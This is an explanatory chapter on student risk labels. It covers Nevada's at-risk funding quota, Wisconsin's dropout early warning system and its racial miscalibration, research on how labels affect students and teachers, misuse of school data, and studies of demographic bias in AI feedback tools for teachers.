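Between 2022–23 and 2023–24, the number of students with at-risk funding fell by less than 4%, from 63,047 to 60,793, but which students had it changed much more. Tanner and colleagues compared this turnover with what would have happened under direct certification. All percentages in the table are shares of the first year's group.

| Reason for the change | Score: left | Score: joined | Direct certification: left | Direct certification: joined |
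|---|---|---|---|---|
| New score, or change in certification | 27% | 30% | 12% | 9% |
| Moved out of or into Nevada's public schools | 17% | 12% | 14% | 13% |
| Moved to or from another funding category | 3% | 1% | 3% | 2% |
| All reasons | 47% | 43% | 28% | 24% |

The 27% who left because of their scores numbered 16,984. Excluding students who moved away or changed category, about a third lost their at-risk status in a single year.

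Some of these students had really improved, while for others the change was only regression to the mean. Some may not have changed at all, because students could also lose their status through a change in their percentile rank, as Omar did (Nevada Commission on School Funding, *Meeting Minutes Summary*, 2025). The turnover figure combines all three groups, and two years of lists are not enough to tell them apart.

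Turnover can be high even when a score is not mostly noise. If scores in the two years follow a bell curve and have a fairly high correlation of 0.82, about a third of the students in the bottom fifth will have left it by the second year. Direct certification has less turnover partly because it covers a larger group. A similar number of students, 17,443, would have lost their certification, but out of about 150,000. Another reason is that a family's benefits don't depend on how a child's grades and attendance compare with everyone else's.

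The turnover matters more because the money arrives late. Nevada has based each year's at-risk funding on the count from the previous October. By the following October, 47% of the students in that count were no longer in the funded group. A school that wanted to spend the money on those students would find that many had new scores or had left the state's public schools.

Districts get money according to how many at-risk students they have, so turnover hurts their budgets only when gains and losses do not cancel out. They canceled out in Clark County, but many other districts saw large changes.

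| District | At-risk students, 2022–23 | Change by 2023–24 | Change under direct certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | 53,670 | 0% | −5% |
| Washoe | 5,057 | −36% | −7% |
| Lyon | 526 | −37% | −19% |
| Nye | 449 | −28% | −3% |
| Douglas | 171 | −43% | +1% |
| Lincoln | 43 | +63% | +4% |

Large swings are expected in Lincoln, where 27 more students produced a 63% increase. Washoe, which includes Reno, is much bigger, and it lost 1,833 at-risk students, about half of them because of new scores. A Washoe representative told lawmakers that the district's at-risk funding had fallen from $15 million to $10 million, about what losing a third of its at-risk students would produce.

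Washoe may have lost at-risk students because its students improved, but the quota could also explain the loss. Over the same year, Clark had a net gain of 3,529 at-risk students because of new scores. When scores worsen in a district with 85% of the state's at-risk students, the statewide cut-off moves, and some students elsewhere lose their places in the quota even if their own scores have not changed. The published counts do not show how much of Washoe's loss happened this way.

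Record-keeping can have the same effect. Some principals told researchers that they did not know which facts went into the score and so might not be entering them all. Infinite Campus shows districts their students' scores but keeps the weight of each factor secret. If one district starts recording absences more thoroughly, its students may get worse scores and take at-risk places from students in a district that has not.

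### Losing money when students improve

The advocacy group Educate Nevada Now argues in *Hope for Systemic Support for At-Risk Students Reduced to Triage* that the state punishes success, because a school that uses at-risk money to raise a student's score then loses that money. Under direct certification, which the group prefers, a school could help its students without losing their funding, because good teaching does not change a family's income.

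The objection is good, but it applies to any rule based on how students are doing. The problem could be worse with a fixed level. If every student in Nevada improved, a fixed level would cut the state's total at-risk funding, whereas the quota would still fund a fifth of students. The quota moves money from schools whose students improve to those whose students improve less. That may be fair if the improvement lasts without the extra support, and harmful if it does not.

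Educate Nevada Now overstates some of its evidence. It describes the nearly 17,000 students who lost their status as if they had begun to succeed, though some had only had a better year or been displaced by students ranked at higher risk. It also says that the score led to a swing of nearly 30% in resources, but that figure is the share of students who changed status. Statewide, the gains and losses from new scores almost cancelled out. Students who lose the status may also keep their support if their school can afford it without the extra funding.

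The group's district budget figures are harder to dismiss. It reports that Clark County lost $36 million in at-risk funding in the 2025–26 school year, roughly the funding for 11,000 students. In the two years that Tanner and colleagues studied, Clark's count had fallen by only 49 students. A district can therefore look stable over two years and still face a sudden cut.

### What counts as a fifth

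In 2025, a subcommittee of the Nevada State Board of Education looked for a definition that schools could understand and plan around. At its August meeting, according to the board's *Summary Minutes of the Board Meeting* (2025), consultants warned against relying too much on opaque algorithms. They also said that picking out only the "tails", the students at the far end of a distribution, is statistically volatile.

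Some of the alternatives also relied on cutoffs. One would have selected directly certified students who scored in the bottom fifth on state tests. Depending on the details, this covered about 10% to 20% of the state's 120,000 directly certified students, or 12,000 to 24,000 children, far fewer than the existing score covered. It would be easier to explain, but students just above the cutoff would still be left out. Many students in kindergarten and grades 10 and 11 also had no suitable test results.

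In October, the subcommittee debated what "quintile" means, according to that month's *Summary Minutes of the Board Meeting* (Nevada State Board of Education, 2025). Members asked whether it meant 20% of all students, the lowest 20% of test scores, or the lowest 20% of students from poor families. In a state with 100,000 students, 42,000 of them directly certified, a fifth of all students is 20,000, but a fifth of the certified students is only 8,400. A deputy attorney general read out the law, which refers to the fifth of students most in need and leaves the state free to choose how to measure need.

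The subcommittee's chair, Angela Orr, suggested covering directly certified students who were below grade level. With that fixed cutoff, the number of students who qualified could rise and fall with their results. Yet Orr also said the aim was to reach about 20% of the state's students. If officials adjust the cutoff each year to reach that share, they will again be using a quota.

The Commission on School Funding, which advises on the formula, took up the same problem in November 2025. Its members debated the fixed 20% and asked for ways to smooth the changes in funding. They also wanted an index with fewer variables that could match the score's accuracy. In December, the commission asked its consultants whether students in other states lose resources they need when they move out of the at-risk category (Nevada Commission on School Funding, 2025).

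The Nevada Commission on School Funding's *Official Minutes Summary* (2026) for January describes two of the options the commission considered. One was to average the current and previous years' counts. Washoe's 36% drop would have been 18% in the first year, and the rest would have followed in the second if its count stayed low. The other was to use whichever count was higher. That would have spared Washoe any cut for a year, but the state would have paid for more than a fifth of its students, because growing districts would use their new counts and shrinking districts their old ones. Both options would have steadied districts' budgets without making the list of students more accurate.

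In April 2026, the Commission voted to use a single count in the current school year, so that funding would be based on the latest list. This would shorten the delay, though a district's count of at-risk students could still fall by a third from one count to the next.

Removing the one-fifth quota would require a change in the law. In March 2024, the Commission voted to propose that the state board decide every two years how many students qualify. The Nevada Commission on School Funding's *Bill Draft Request* (2026) listed this proposal as one of four possible topics for the only bill the Commission may request for a regular legislative session. The question was still open in May 2026. By November, falling enrolment had become a pressing concern for the whole formula. *What's behind Nevada's K-12 funding crisis, and how can it be fixed?* (Hernandez, 2026) reports that state and district officials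 were proposing changes to give shrinking districts more stable funding.

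## Wisconsin's dropout predictions

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), which the state's education department launched in 2012, gave schools a list of students and predictions but, unlike Nevada's at-risk score, no money. The department wanted to raise graduation rates and narrow some of the widest graduation gaps in the country. In 2019–20, over 94% of Wisconsin's White students graduated on time, compared with 75% of its Black students. Perdomo and colleagues studied the scores and later graduation records of about 215,000 eighth-graders, in what they describe as the first large-scale evaluation of such a system's long-term effects.

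### Scores and colours

DEWS used more than 40 facts about each student and their school. Some, such as attendance, suspensions and test scores, described how the student was doing. Others were outside the student's control, including race, gender, disability and whether family income was low enough for free or reduced-price lunches. In *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm*, The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, reported finding no mention of race, gender or lunch status in the department's guide for schools.

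Every year the department trained a new model for each grade, using the five latest cohorts whose graduation results it knew. The eighth-grade model for 2020–21 was trained on students who were in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16, so some of its data was nine years old. Perdomo and colleagues describe scores for grades 5 to 8, while the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* gives grades 6 to 9, probably because each score used data from the previous school year.

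The score was a predicted chance of graduating on time, from 0 to 100, so a low score meant a high risk. The cut-off was 78.5, and most scores had a margin of error of about 3 points. Students were red (high risk) if the whole range within their margin of error was below the cut-off, green (low risk) if it was all above, and yellow (moderate risk) if it included the cut-off.

The table shows what the shares and graduation rates that Perdomo and colleagues report would mean for 1,000 students.

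| Label | Approximate score | Students | Graduated on time | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Below 75.5 | 110 | 77 | 33 |
| Yellow | 75.5 to 81.5 | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Green | Above 81.5 | 830 | 805 | 25 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 932 | 68 |

A yellow label meant only that a score was too close to the cut-off to classify the student either way, so it had the same weakness as the middle tier at the Ontario college.

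Schools received the list twice a year. Its main users were high-school counsellors, who used it to decide which incoming ninth-graders to look at first. The department recommended starting with the students marked red but did not require it.

### Accepting false alarms to miss fewer students

Of the 110 students with a red label, 77 would graduate on time. In PBS Wisconsin's *Todd Feathers on the Wisconsin Dropout Early Warning System* (2023), the Markup reporter who investigated DEWS explained that its designers had accepted more such false alarms to catch more of the students who would drop out.

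A cut-off of 78.5 is defensible if a flag leads to a conversation with a counsellor. With accurate scores, it would flag students whose risk of not graduating on time was above 21.5%. That makes sense for a school that considers a missed student about 3.7 times as bad as a false alarm (78.5 / 21.5). Perdomo and colleagues report that the department chose the cut-off to balance the number of students in each tier.

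DEWS scores consistently understated students' chances of graduating on time. The department told schools that a score of 60 meant that 60% of similar past students had graduated on time. But about 80% of non-White students with that score graduated on time, and the rate for White students was even higher. The cut-off of 78.5 therefore produced more false alarms than a school would expect from that number.

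Even so, DEWS missed many students. In the table, about half of those who did not graduate on time were not labeled red, and more than a third were labeled green. Feathers told PBS that the system was right 97% of the time when it predicted that a student would graduate. That is a small improvement on assuming that everyone will graduate, which would be right for 93% of the students in the table.

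The Markup's best-known finding was that DEWS was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time when it predicted that a student would not graduate on time. This is broadly consistent with the table, where the error rate is 70% for red labels alone and 75% for red and yellow together. Students with a red label were still more than seven times as likely as other students to finish late or not at all.

### Two findings about race

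The Markup also reported that these predictions were wrong significantly more often for Black and Hispanic students than for White students. Its main article, *False Alarm* (2023), put the gap between Black and White students at 42 percentage points. However, Perdomo and colleagues found that the scores were more accurate for non-White students and may have put White students ahead of equally at-risk non-White students.

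Among students who really had an 80% chance of graduating on time, non-White students scored around 60 and White students around 35. Both scores are too low, but 60 is closer to 80, so in that sense DEWS was more accurate for non-White students. A counsellor who started with the lowest scores would still reach the White students first.

Suppose a district has 1,000 non-White and 1,000 White students. Among the non-White students, 500 have an 80% chance of graduating and a score of 60. Among the White students, 50 have an 80% chance and a score of 35. Everyone else has a 96% chance and a green label.

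| | Non-White students | White students |
|---|---|---|
| Red labels | 500 | 50 |
| Red labels that are false alarms | 400 | 40 |
| All students who graduate | 880 | 952 |
| False-alarm rate (false alarms / graduates) | 45% | 4% |
| Share of red labels that are false alarms | 80% | 80% |

The false-alarm rate is 41 points higher for non-White students, mainly because far more of them are at risk. They also receive most of the mistaken labels. Yet if the district can help only 50 students and starts with the lowest scores, all 50 will be White.

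Different base rates make some gap in false alarms unavoidable, as the conflict between fairness measures shows. The order of the queue is a separate fault, caused by scores that mean different things for different groups. Perdomo and colleagues say designers of such systems should correct this fault.

This explanation works only if The Markup's 42 points refer to the false-alarm rate. Its summary could also mean that a larger share of Black students' flags were wrong. A 42-point gap in that share would be hard to reconcile with the study by Perdomo and colleagues, in which White students graduated more often than non-White students with the same score. But that result may not hold for Black students alone, because the study grouped all non-White students together.

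Leaving race out of the model would still have left information about race in the other data. Perdomo and colleagues predicted whether a student was White using only school and district data, and they were wrong 17% of the time. Giving the more common answer for every student would have been wrong 25% of the time.

### Whether a red label helped

Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity to test whether the labels improved graduation rates. They compared 1,888 students whose scores were within one point of the line between yellow and red, in districts that checked DEWS at least once a year. Students on the two sides of the line had similar attendance, backgrounds and schools, so a difference in graduation rates would probably be due to the label and the school's response to it.

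They estimated that a red label instead of a yellow one raised the chance of graduating on time by 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 11.6. For a yellow label instead of a green one, the estimate was 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1.

An effect of 5 percentage points would be valuable, since that is about the difference in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. But the data are also compatible with no effect or a small harmful one. The estimate for red labels fell to 2.4 points when Perdomo and colleagues doubled the width of the band around the line and rose to 5.7 when they halved it, and both confidence intervals still included zero.

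Many reports said flatly that DEWS had no effect. The Markup based this claim on findings that the researchers had shared before publication, and Feathers repeated it on television. In the September 2023 revision of their paper and the version they presented at a conference in 2025, Perdomo and colleagues conclude that DEWS may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but that they cannot reliably rule out that it had no benefit. The Markup was more careful in its later coverage, with García Mathewson writing in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report* that the label "may not have helped students at all".

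The estimate also compares only two warning labels, for students near the cutoff between them, so it cannot show how a red label affected a student with a score of 20 or how many students would have graduated without DEWS.

If the labels did little, one reason may be that schools did not know what to do with them. Jared Knowles, who designed DEWS, and Clune identified this problem early, in *Delivery of State-provided Predictive Analytics to Schools* (2016). They wrote that the department could supply data and training but had little power to make schools act, and that such a policy often has "just enough power to reach the threshold of the school".

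About two-thirds of Wisconsin districts logged in to DEWS at least once a year between 2018 and 2021, but only 38% of the 80 districts that answered The Markup's informal survey said they used the predictions. One superintendent told The Markup, "They just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out.'" Staff in Cudahy, near Milwaukee, had not known about the predictions, and two students there first heard of DEWS from a journalist, as Townsend (2023) recalls in *We're Not Living a Predicted Life*.

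Predictions also did not always lead to help. Middle schools in Racine once used DEWS to choose students for a "Violence Free Zone" programme, which included sending disruptive students to a separate classroom. An average effect close to zero could therefore include some students who benefited and others whom the school's response set back.

### Choosing schools instead of students

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether Wisconsin needed individual predictions. They trained two new models on about 160,000 students and tested them on another 40,000. One used everything in the data. The other used only facts about schools and districts, such as average test scores, spending per student and local income, so it gave classmates the same prediction.

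They then looked at the 11% of students whom each model rated most at risk, the same share that DEWS labelled red.

| Highest-risk 11% | Using all data | Using school and district data |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated on time | 61% | 68% |
| Average attendance | 88% | 91% |
| Average test scores | 1.1 SD below the state average | 0.7 SD below |
| Boys | 63% | 52.5% |

Among 1,000 students, each list would have 110 names. About 43 of the students on the individual list would not graduate on time, compared with about 35 on the school-based list.

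Perdomo and colleagues argue that this difference does not matter for deciding whom to help. Suppose that support adds 5 percentage points to a student's chance of graduating. Helping 110 students then produces 5.5 extra graduates on average, whichever list they come from. Only students whose chance is already above 95% would gain less than the full 5 points. The full model gave everyone on the school-based list a chance of 85% or less, so the argument holds even if support adds 12 points, the top of the range Perdomo and colleagues had estimated for DEWS.

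This result depends on support adding the same number of percentage points to every student's chance of graduating on time. If support instead halved each student's risk of not graduating on time, the individual list would produce about 21 extra graduates and the school-based list about 18. The school-based list could produce more than the individual list if students who were closer to graduating responded better to support. Perdomo and colleagues find this plausible because the students on the school-based list had better attendance and test scores. Their study cannot settle this because its estimates for particular groups of students were very imprecise and came only from students near the cut-off.

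The two lists are similar because disadvantage in Wisconsin is so concentrated. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of all students who leave without a diploma. Their graduation rates are close to 70%, over two-thirds of their students are Black or Hispanic, and over 90% qualify for free or reduced-price lunches. If these schools raised their graduation rates to the state average of 90%, almost 7% fewer Wisconsin students would leave without a diploma.

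Information about groups is useful here because the decision is also about a group. A state can use a school's past results to fund smaller classes there without predicting what any student will do. In England in 2020, by contrast, a school's past results helped set the grade of a student who might have been nothing like her predecessors. The school-based list would be a bad reason to tell a student that she is likely to drop out, since 68% of the students on it graduate on time, but she can benefit from a smaller class without anyone labelling her.

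In 2011, before Wisconsin built DEWS, its education department asked for $20 million for "Every Child a Graduate" grants, which would have gone directly to struggling districts. According to The Markup, then-governor Scott Walker rejected the request and cut nearly $800 million from state school funding. The department then turned to prediction as a high-tech alternative.

The main drawback of choosing schools is that it overlooks struggling students in more successful ones. In the test data, 10% of students were outside the school-based list but had less than a 90% chance of graduating according to the full model. Few of them were in the very best schools, where almost nobody had a low predicted chance, so most probably attended schools in the middle. Perdomo and colleagues expect counsellors at better-resourced schools to have more time for these students, but did not test whether they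 get help. A state could reduce the problem by using school data to distribute money and leaving counsellors to identify individual students from current attendance and grades.

### When individual predictions are worth their cost

School data can replace individual predictions only where schools differ enough. If every school had the same graduation rate, a school's record would not show where to send help, and only individual data could distinguish between students. Perdomo and colleagues think their result may hold in similar states such as Minnesota or Illinois, but they warn against applying it to a place as different as New York City. Two of them, Rediet Abebe and Moritz Hardt, later analyzed the problem mathematically with Ali Shirali and reached the conclusion that gives their paper its title, *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low* (2024).

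The value of prediction also depends on what else the money could buy. Unai Fischer-Abaigar, Christoph Kern and Juan Perdomo (2025) compare improving predictions with expanding a programme to reach more people. The Wisconsin figures allow a rough version of that comparison. A school-based list would need at least 134 places per 1,000 students, instead of 110, to include the same 43 future non-graduates as the individual list. If the aim is to reach as many of these students as possible, individual data is therefore worth about 24 extra places per 1,000 students. The state should pay for those places instead if they would cost less than building the system, training staff and dealing with its errors.

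DEWS was probably cheap by that standard. *Of Needles and Haystacks*, Knowles's 2015 paper on its design, explains that it used only data schools already had to report. But its predictions may have been worth less than 24 places. Perdomo and colleagues tested the individual model in this comparison on students from the same years as those it was trained on, which gave it an advantage over DEWS, which had to predict results for later cohorts. DEWS's scores had an AUC, a measure of how well they ranked students, of 0.80. The model that used only school and district data did about as well in its easier test, and adding individual data raised its AUC by 0.08.

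### The withdrawal of the scores

The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction removed DEWS scores from its website for schools on 12 October 2023, six months after The Markup's investigation. It also withdrew a companion system that predicted readiness for college and careers. In a letter to district administrators, the department called this a pause while it explored data tools that would meet the current needs of schools and students. It did not mention race, accuracy or the investigation in the letter, but a spokesman had told García Mathewson shortly before that the department had been hearing concerns for some time.

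DEWS was still paused in August 2026, when the department wrote on its DEWS page that it was evaluating the system's future and named no replacement. The department tells districts to use their own data to prevent dropouts. This may change which students get attention, because Clune and Knowles noted that schools' own lists of at-risk students did not always match the DEWS lists. It also leaves each district to check its own methods for bias, with data on far fewer students than the state had.

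Graduation rates have not fallen since the DEWS scores were withdrawn. In 2024–25, 92% of students graduated on time, the highest rate since the state adopted its current measure in 2009–10, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *New, certified student data available on DPI's WISEdash Public Portal* (2026). This does not show that DEWS was useless, because students who graduated on time in 2025 had started high school in 2021, when counsellors could still see their scores. The first students to go through eighth grade after the withdrawal will not finish high school until 2028, and even then a change in the graduation rate could have many other causes.

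## What labels do to students and to those who teach them

Wisconsin's red labels could affect students who did not know about them only through the adults who saw the list. Students see other labels directly. A label can change later results by altering what students believe about their own ability, what teachers expect of them, or which courses the school offers them. It can also lead an institution to watch students or push them out. Researchers have causal evidence on how students and teachers respond to labels, though the effects are often small and not always in the same direction. The evidence that institutions watch or push out labeled students comes from individual cases, which prove that this happens but not how often.

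### Students just above and below a cut-off

Massachusetts gives students a score and one of four labels on its state maths test. In the 2000s the labels were, from lowest to highest, Warning, Needs Improvement, Proficient and Advanced. A regression discontinuity, which compares students just above and just below a cut-off, can show whether the label itself matters.

*How Performance Information Affects Human-Capital Investment Decisions* (Papay, Murnane and Willett, 2011) makes this comparison for low-income students in the state's 22 urban districts. It uses cut-offs at which the label had no official consequences for the student, and colleges did not see the labels. The p-value in the table is the chance of an estimate at least this far from zero if the label made no difference.

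| Better label | Grade | Effect on college entry |
|---|---|---|
| Needs Improvement instead of Warning | 8 | +2.1 percentage points (p = 0.056) |
| Proficient instead of Needs Improvement | 8 and 10 | None found |
| Advanced instead of Proficient | 8 | None found |
| Advanced instead of Proficient | 10 | +5.1 percentage points (p = 0.024) |

The tenth-grade effect came mainly from students who had said just before the test that they did not plan to attend a four-year college. Among them, the Advanced label raised college entry from about 39% to 49%. The label had no clear effect on students who already planned to attend one.

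This pattern suggests that at least part of the effect came from students' own reactions to their labels, since teachers were unlikely to know who planned to go to college. Parents may have reacted too. One family might respond to a bad label by giving up on college, while another might pay for a tutor.

A gap at a cut-off could mean that the better label encouraged students or that the worse one discouraged them. Papay and colleagues used students' earlier results to help tell which had happened. Near the bottom, the label affected only eighth-graders who had previously scored above Warning, which suggests that an unexpected bad label discouraged them. Near the top, the effect looked more like encouragement.

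Only one of the five comparisons, the tenth-grade one, was statistically significant at the 5% level. If labels had no effect and the five estimates were independent, there would still be about an 11% chance of at least one result that strong.

Another reason for caution is that a larger study in Michigan, *The Effect of Test Score Performance Labels on Post-Secondary Educational Outcomes* (Brownstein, 2023), found no evidence of a large effect on college outcomes. Brownstein used the records of about 717,000 eleventh-graders and looked at the highest and lowest cut-offs in maths and reading. Some estimates were statistically significant, but almost none held up when Brownstein changed the width of the band around the cut-off. This may be because Michigan's exam then included the ACT, a college admissions test, which gave students a more useful score to go by. Another possibility is that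 the Massachusetts effect is real but limited to low-income students who are undecided about college.

Evidence from England also suggests that labels matter most to poorer students. Until 2009, English students took national tests at about age 14 and received a level for each subject, but neither they nor their teachers saw the marks behind it. *Might progress assessments hinder equitable progress?* (Alcott, 2017) compared students who just reached level 6 with students who just missed it. Reaching level 6 in English raised A-level enrolment by 9 percentage points, while reaching it in maths had no significant effect overall. Among students from lower social classes, reaching level 6 in English appeared to raise university entry by 21 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 39.

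Twenty-one points would be an extraordinarily large effect for one grade at age 14, and the true figure may be much smaller. Nearly half the original sample had dropped out of the survey by the time it covered university. Examiners also re-marked papers that fell up to three marks below a boundary but not those just above it, so reaching level 6 did not depend on chance alone. Alcott found little sign that re-marking favoured particular social groups.

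The English result may reflect what schools did as well as what students felt. Teachers could use the levels to sort students into ability groups or choose who sat the harder version of an exam. Brownstein notes that a Massachusetts study by Avery and Goodman found that the Advanced label made Black and Hispanic students 2.5 percentage points more likely to take Advanced Placement (AP) Calculus, a college-level course. This is direct evidence that labels can affect which courses students take, though it does not show whether students or their schools made the difference.

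### Warnings that helped

Danish studies found that a lower label can improve results. Denmark gives parents of third-graders one of five labels for a maths test, from "considerably below average" to "considerably above average", without the score. According to Brownstein, children who just missed a higher label later scored 0.06 standard deviations better in sixth-grade maths. Beuchert, Eriksen and Krægpøth, in *The impact of standardized test feedback in math*, conclude that telling parents how their child performed can help at any level of ability.

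Denmark also used to tell students in Year 8 whether they were "ready" for upper secondary education. Those with a grade average below 4 were judged academically "not ready", but were assessed again the following year. Aarhus University's *Wake-up call in Year 8 leads to higher grades and more education* describes a study by Søren Albeck Nielsen and Thorbjørn Sejr Guul of students on either side of that cutoff. Those just below it got better exam results at the end of lower secondary school than those just above it, and more of them completed upper secondary and entered higher education. The gains were largest for girls and for students from poorer backgrounds.

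This seems to have come from the students' own efforts. They reported concentrating more in class and cut back on part-time jobs, while teachers gave them no more support than students who had narrowly been declared ready. Their well-being did not suffer, and on average they felt safer and less lonely than those students. The study does not show how students would react if they were far below the academic cut-off or if the school judged them "not ready" for personal or social reasons. The Danish parliament had already voted in 2023 to abolish the assessment.

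Nielsen attributes the benefit to an early warning and a genuine second chance. Other research fits that explanation. In earlier work, Papay and colleagues found that narrowly failing a Massachusetts exam required for graduation made low-income urban students less likely to finish high school. Jason Lindo, Nicholas Sanders and Philip Oreopoulos (2010) studied academic probation at a Canadian university, where students with low grades had to improve or face suspension. Probation led some students to leave, while those who returned got better grades. A college that looked only at the returning students would have concluded that the warning did no harm.

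These comparisons don't prove that the second chance made the difference, because the countries, ages and stakes all differ, but they suggest that a school should think about what a student can do with a warning. Ines, the invented ninth-grader from Montana, could do little if she were told only that she has a 22% chance of not graduating. She could do more if her counsellor told her that she needs to make up one failed course, offered her a place in a summer class and arranged to review her attendance in six weeks.

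### What teachers expect

In the 1960s, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson gave an IQ test to children at a California elementary school and told their teachers that it had identified certain pupils who were about to "bloom". They had actually chosen those pupils at random. Over the next year, they reported in *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968), the chosen pupils gained about 12 IQ points and the others about 8.

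Almost all of this difference came from the first two grades, where the 19 named children gained more than their classmates, by about 15 points in first grade and 10 in second. From third grade up, the average difference was close to zero. The psychologist Robert Thorndike soon objected that the test did not work for the youngest children, some of whose starting scores implied absurdly low IQs. Regression to the mean should have affected both groups alike, but with so few children and such a noisy test, chance could still have produced much of the gap.

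Later research supports a smaller effect. Stephen Raudenbush (1984) combined 18 experiments of this kind and found that the false information had less effect the better teachers already knew their students, and close to none if they had known them for more than about two weeks. Lee Jussim and Kent Harber (2005) reviewed 35 years of studies and concluded that teachers' expectations change students' results, but usually only a little, and that these effects tend to fade. Expectations predict results mainly because teachers are often right. Jussim and Harber thought larger effects were possible for students from stigmatised groups.

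Nicholas Papageorge, Seth Gershenson and Kyung Min Kang (2020) used a national American survey in which two teachers each predicted how far the same tenth-grader would go in education. They used disagreements between the two teachers to separate the effect of teachers' expectations from the student's ability. A 10% rise in expectations increased the chance of completing college by about 1.2%. White teachers were less optimistic about Black students than other teachers were.

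Raudenbush's finding matters for early warning systems because Wisconsin's counsellors got their lists before they had met the incoming ninth-graders, when outside information can most influence an adult's view. Unlike Rosenthal and Jacobson's list, a dropout score contains real information, so a counsellor should take some notice of it. But she may give it too much weight and assume that a student with a red label will probably not graduate, although most of them did.

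Mia Townsend and Maurice Newton, two Black students at a Wisconsin high school, gave their views of the system in The Markup. Newton said that the words "high risk" do nothing to motivate students who are already struggling. Townsend had often made the honour roll, but her grades went up and down during a difficult year, and her counsellor would not recommend her for AP courses. Newton and her parents encouraged her to apply anyway, and she took AP Literature and AP Psychology and enjoyed both. The counsellor was reacting to Townsend's grades, and nothing in her account suggests that a dropout score played a part. But her experience shows how much can depend on how one adult interprets a bad year. A student without such encouragement might have accepted the counsellor's advice.

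### Data collected for support and used against students

School records can also be used to label students for purposes other than teaching. In November 2020, the *Tampa Bay Times* revealed that the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, kept a list of 420 students it considered at risk of turning to crime. The office had combined school data on grades, attendance and discipline with child-welfare records, so a D or an F counted against a child, as did having been abused. Families did not know about the list, and the school superintendent told the newspaper he had not known the sheriff was using the data this way.

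The sheriff's office said the list helped its school-based deputies offer students mentoring and other support. But many students with poor grades and attendance never commit a crime, and for them a false alarm could mean years of police attention. In 2021, the U.S. Department of Education opened an investigation into the data sharing, and the school district restricted what deputies could see.

The sheriff's office also ran a related programme in which deputies repeatedly visited the homes of people it had listed as likely offenders, and sometimes fined their families for things such as overgrown grass. Four residents sued in 2021 with the help of the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm. In a December 2024 settlement, the office admitted violating their constitutional rights, paid $105,000 and agreed not to restart the programme. The lawsuit challenged the visits, so the settlement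 did not resolve whether a sheriff may build such a list from school records.

Mount St. Mary's University in Maryland planned to use a survey to get struggling students to leave. In 2015 it gave new students a questionnaire that included questions about their mental health, and told them there were no wrong answers. In January 2016 the student newspaper, *The Mountain Echo*, reported that the president, Simon Newman, had wanted to use the results to help find 20 to 25 students who would leave by late September, before the university counted its new class. They would then be left out of the official retention rate, the share of students who return for a second year.

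This would improve the figure because students who leave before the count are excluded from it. In a hypothetical class of 450 where 350 students return, retention is 350/450, or 77.8%. If 25 of the 100 who would have left anyway go before the count, retention rises to 350/425, or 82.4%, although no student has received any help. The university could report an improvement even if most of the students it pushed out would have succeeded. If 19 of the 25 would have stayed, retention would be 331/425, or 77.9%, which is still slightly higher than before.

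Newman argued that an early conversation and a tuition refund were kinder than letting students run up debt. Staff did not hand over the names in time, and the university never carried out the plan. After the story broke, the university dismissed two professors, one of them the newspaper's adviser, then reinstated them amid national protests. Newman resigned at the end of February 2016. Both this case and Pasco's came to light through journalists rather than through any check on how the institutions used their data.

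### The same essay from a different student

Teachers now also pass labels on to language models. A teacher might paste in an essay, mention that the writer has a learning disability, and ask for feedback. To test whether such details change the feedback, researchers give the model the same work many times and vary only the description of the student. They have to compare many outputs because a model can respond differently to the same prompt.

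*Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) tested how descriptions of a student changed AI feedback on 600 eighth-grade essays, using GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and two versions of Llama 3. The researchers asked each model to act as an English teacher, then added one sentence about the student, such as that the student was Black, was unmotivated or did not meet academic standards. They looked for words that appeared significantly more often under one description than another. When the description mentioned a minority race, English-learner status or a disability, the feedback often contained more praise and less substantive criticism. Earlier studies had found the same pattern in human teachers, especially White teachers responding to minority students.

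The evidence is firmer for descriptions of students' learning needs and motivation than for descriptions of their race and gender. Tan and colleagues used two essay topics, community service and a landform on Mars. For learning needs and motivation, 63% to 72% of the most distinctive words were the same for both topics. For race and gender, the overlap was only 24% to 38%, although many of the other words were near-synonyms. Names such as Lakisha or Juan had smaller and less consistent effects than an explicit statement of race. Few teachers would tell a chatbot a student's race, but many might mention a disability or low grades, so the results for disability and low grades are probably more important for classrooms.

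Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2025), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, used 600 student essays to test six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for gender bias. In one experiment they swapped gendered words in the essays, and in another they told the model whether the author was male or female. They then converted the feedback into lists of numbers that represent its meaning and used these to measure how much the feedback had changed.

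In all six models, changing male words to female ones altered the feedback more than the reverse. Stating the author's gender made a difference only in the GPT and Llama models. Feedback tended to leave the writer more choices after male cues and was more controlling after female cues. The size of the change alone does not show that feedback got worse. Swapping words also changes the people in an essay and sometimes their jobs, so part of the change could be a reasonable response to a different text.

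Leaving out the student's name and background may not be enough to prevent biased scoring. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) reports that GPT-4o could often infer a student's gender and language background from the writing alone. When it guessed, it was right about gender 86% to 96% of the time and about whether English was the writer's first language 75% to 87% of the time. On some sets of essays, its scoring errors for non-native writers were larger when it had identified them as non-native. That could be bias, but essays that are easier to identify as non-native may also be harder to score.

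### Behaviour plans for Annie and Lakeesha

The most widely reported test was part of a 2025 review of four AI assistants for teachers by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for children. According to Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025), the non-profit asked MagicSchool and Google's Gemini for ways to handle a student who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively. It made the same request 50 times with names common among White Americans and 50 times with names common among Black Americans.

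Common Sense Media found that the plans for students with Black-sounding names were more punitive. For Annie, Gemini recommended calm, "non-escalating" responses and consistent positive reinforcement. For Lakeesha, it recommended "immediate" responses to aggression. Kareem's plan was short and mentioned no positive reinforcement.

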